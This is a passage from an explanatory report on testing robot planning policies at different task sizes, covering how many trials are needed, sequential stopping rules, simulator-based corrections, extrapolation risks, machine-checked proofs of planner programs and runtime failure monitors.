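Alternating between policies during testing protects the comparison against unnoticed changes in conditions. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after the researchers reorganised the lab, it failed all eight runs from the same starting arrangements. At its earlier success rate, it would fail all eight runs only about once in 4,400 sets of eight. If the researchers had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they might have blamed the second policy for the drop.

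The number of runs matters because a large gap in success rates can come from only a few runs. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculate an 11% probability that the policy with the lower success rate is actually better. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, that probability would be almost zero.

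The TRI team followed a similar procedure, with 50 real-world trials for each task, policy and condition. Many of the effects it found were measurable only with more trials than usual, so it concluded that many robotics papers may be reporting noise. It also aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see. When planners are compared across problem sizes, two of them may both solve nearly every problem with three blocks and almost none with thirty, so most of the trials should go to the sizes in between.

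Scoring errors also limit what a test can show. Other reviewers checked about a quarter of the team's recorded runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those they checked. Disagreement at that rate hardly affects a comparison of 50% with 70% success, but in a test meant to show 99% reliability, it would leave about seven of the 299 verdicts in doubt.

### Stopping early

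The number of trials needed to compare two planners depends on how much their performance differs, which nobody knows in advance. If researchers run 50 trials, check the result, and add more when it is unclear, an ordinary statistical test becomes a form of p-hacking, because each check is another chance to find a difference that is due to luck. Five evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

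Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a test for comparing two policies that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false positive. Before the trials begin, a program divides that risk equally among the possible stopping points. For each point, it calculates which pairs of success counts are uneven enough to stop the test without exceeding the risk allowed up to that point, whatever success rate two equally good policies might share. The evaluator then runs trials until the counts are uneven enough to stop or the maximum is reached.

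In one experiment, one version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it would have stopped after 23, so a generous maximum adds few trials. Across the experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier tests of this kind.

Small differences in success rate still take many trials to detect. One policy put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials under one set of conditions and 59% under another, with more objects on the counter. These trials were too few for STEP to show whether the difference was real. If those were the true rates, the evaluator would have to plan for up to 500 trials under each set of conditions. In a simulated comparison of two policies, STEP needed 36 trials of each policy on one task and 225 on another. The number needed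 is likely to vary as much across task sizes, so a fixed number of trials per size will be more than necessary at some sizes and too few at others.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but the simulator may be wrong. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) correct for this by running some tasks both in simulation and on the real robot:

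estimated success = success over all simulated tasks + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired tasks.

Suppose the simulated arm solves 80% of 1,000 ten-block tasks. The tester repeats 50 of them on the real arm, which solves 33, whereas the simulated arm solved 41 of the same 50. The real arm's success rate on those 50 tasks is 16 percentage points lower, so subtracting 16 points from 80% gives an estimated real-arm success rate of 64% on ten-block tasks.

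The estimate's precision depends on how often the simulated and real results agree on individual tasks. If they disagree on ten of the 50, the estimate is about as precise as one from 61 real trials alone. If they disagree on 20, it is less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone. In experiments with two robot policies, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. Badithela and colleagues also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

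The correction applies only to the kind of task on which the tester measured it. A simulator can be accurate for three blocks but fail to model how a gripper brushes against neighbouring blocks when there are twenty. A correction measured on three-block tasks would then give a precise but wrong estimate for twenty blocks.

### Sizes with no trials

Exact intervals, STEP and the simulator correction all assume that the test tasks and the robot's future tasks come from the same distribution. A tester can adjust for a different mix of sizes by weighting the success rate at each size by that size's share of future tasks, but this requires trials at every size in the mix. Suppose a robot succeeds at least 90% of the time on tested sizes, and 20% of its future tasks will be larger. Without further assumptions, its overall success rate could be as low as 0.8 × 90% = 72%, because it might fail every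 larger task.

The easiest way to estimate success rates at untested sizes is to fit a curve to the results at tested sizes and extend it. The next table shows two possible curves for a planner tested with up to ten blocks. With a constant risk, each block adds a 1% chance of failure, so the success rate with n blocks is 0.99^n. With a growing risk, the chance of failure per block rises in proportion to the number of blocks.

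| Blocks | Constant risk | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 96% | 98% |
| 6 | 94% | 96% |
| 8 | 92% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

Ten trials at each of the five smallest sizes would usually be too few to tell these curves apart, and even fifty would often not be enough. Yet at 50 blocks the curves differ by more than 50 points. A confidence band around a fitted curve doesn't cover the risk of choosing the wrong curve, because it's calculated as if the curve's shape were correct.

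Some failures appear only above a certain task size, so tests on smaller tasks don't reveal them. On the table described earlier, which has room for 36 blocks, both curves may be accurate up to 36 blocks and useless beyond that. A fixed step limit or the number of message-passing rounds in a graph network can create similar thresholds. Engineers can calculate some of these thresholds in advance and should not extend a curve past them.

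Results on small tasks predicted performance on larger ones for one real planner but not for another. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on single placements predicted its rate on ten placements to within six percentage points. But the six-block planner's results up to six skills showed no sign of its collapse beyond twelve. A partial check is to fit the curve without the largest tested sizes and see whether it predicts the success rates at those sizes. If it does, the curve is a reasonable guide to which size to test next.

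### Proving that a program always works

A proof can cover every size at once. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-Sol write planning programs for 13 domains, together with proofs that they always work. Their method has four steps:

1. A converter translates the domain into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.
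2. A person specifies which instances count as valid. In Spanner, for example, the corridor must not loop back on itself, every nut must start loose, and there must be at least as many spanners as nuts.
3. The language model writes a program that takes any instance and returns a plan. The system tries the program on six small tasks and reports errors back to the model.
4. The model writes a proof that, for every valid instance, each action in the plan is possible when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Lean checks the proof, and the model revises it if Lean rejects it.

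Induction lets a finite proof cover infinitely many sizes. In Spanner, the agent collects every spanner on its way to the nuts. Tightening a nut uses up one spanner and leaves one fewer loose nut. If there were enough spanners before, there are still enough afterwards, so the agent can continue until no loose nuts remain, however many there were at the start.

Stein and colleagues obtained proofs for 12 of the 13 domains, including Rovers, where several learned planners failed on large tasks. Each proof took 9 to 54 minutes. They found no proof for Transport, although the program solved every easy and medium Transport task from the 2023 competition. The program may work at every size, but solving those tasks doesn't prove that it does.

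Stein and colleagues supplied the strategies from earlier work and corrected them where necessary, so the model did not have to discover them. The proofs also concern short programs with explicit steps, and proving the same about the weights of a graph network would be much harder. GPT-6 Astra's competition rules have a weaker guarantee, since the proof shows only that they eventually stop.

A proof holds only for instances that meet its specification. The faulty Satellite program described earlier could fail if an instrument was on at the start. If the specification had required every instrument to start switched off, a proof could be correct and the program would still fail on a satellite that started with an instrument on.

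A proof also holds only in the world that the domain describes, so a blocks-world program proven correct can still run out of space on a real table. An engineer could add the space limit to the domain, but would then need a new program and a new proof.

None of this covers the arm, and neither does BISON's theorem. Even with a perfect plan, each skill in a 20-skill task, such as moving ten blocks to separate spots, has to work about 99.5% of the time for the whole task to succeed 90% of the time. Showing that rate takes about 570 skill executions in a row without a failure. Showing 90% success directly takes at least 29 complete runs, which contain 580 skill executions, so testing skills separately saves almost no work at this task length. Separate tests can support a claim about longer tasks, but only if a skill works as well late in a crowded task as it did in the test.

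### A robot that stops or asks for help

A robot that can't be shown to work at a new size may still be acceptable if it detects problems and stops. Agia describes Sentinel, which monitors a policy while it runs. If the policy outputs actions in overlapping chunks, Sentinel measures how much the predictions differ where the chunks overlap. A large difference suggests erratic behaviour. A vision-language model separately checks whether the task is still progressing. Neither check needs examples of failures.

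These checks detect different faults, and both can miss the same failure. A planner that misjudges a crowded table may make consistent predictions and appear to progress until it reaches a dead end.

A common way to set the alarm threshold for a monitor of this kind is to record the highest score in each of many successful runs and choose a value that 95% of those scores stay below. New successful runs of the same kind will then set off a false alarm about 5% of the time. This rate isn't guaranteed on larger tasks. If the threshold comes from three-skill runs and the risk of a false alarm is the same at every skill, a successful ten-skill run sets off an alarm 16% of the time and a thirty-skill run 40% of the time. Crowded scenes may also raise the scores of runs that are going well. Even where the limit on false alarms holds, it doesn't show how many failures the monitor misses.

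Suppose a robot succeeds on 60% of ten-block tasks. Its monitor catches 90% of failures in time but also interrupts 16% of the runs that would have succeeded. Unnoticed failures fall from 40% of all runs to 4%, but the robot now finishes only 50% of its tasks alone and asks for help in the other 46%. That may be acceptable in a warehouse with staff nearby, but in an empty building nobody could help. A tester should report the rates of unnoticed failures, tasks finished alone and requests for help at each task size, because a monitor could eliminate unnoticed failures by stopping every run, and the robot would then finish no tasks alone.

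The tester has to count an alarm as "in time" only if it comes while the robot can still stop safely, because an alarm after the gripper has knocked a glass off the table is too late to prevent the accident.

Measuring how many failures the monitor catches at a new size requires trials at that size, ideally including many failures. A person can supervise these trials while the robot does useful work, starting just above the largest tested size. If the supervisor records every run, including the uneventful ones, each run adds evidence about both the planner and its monitor.
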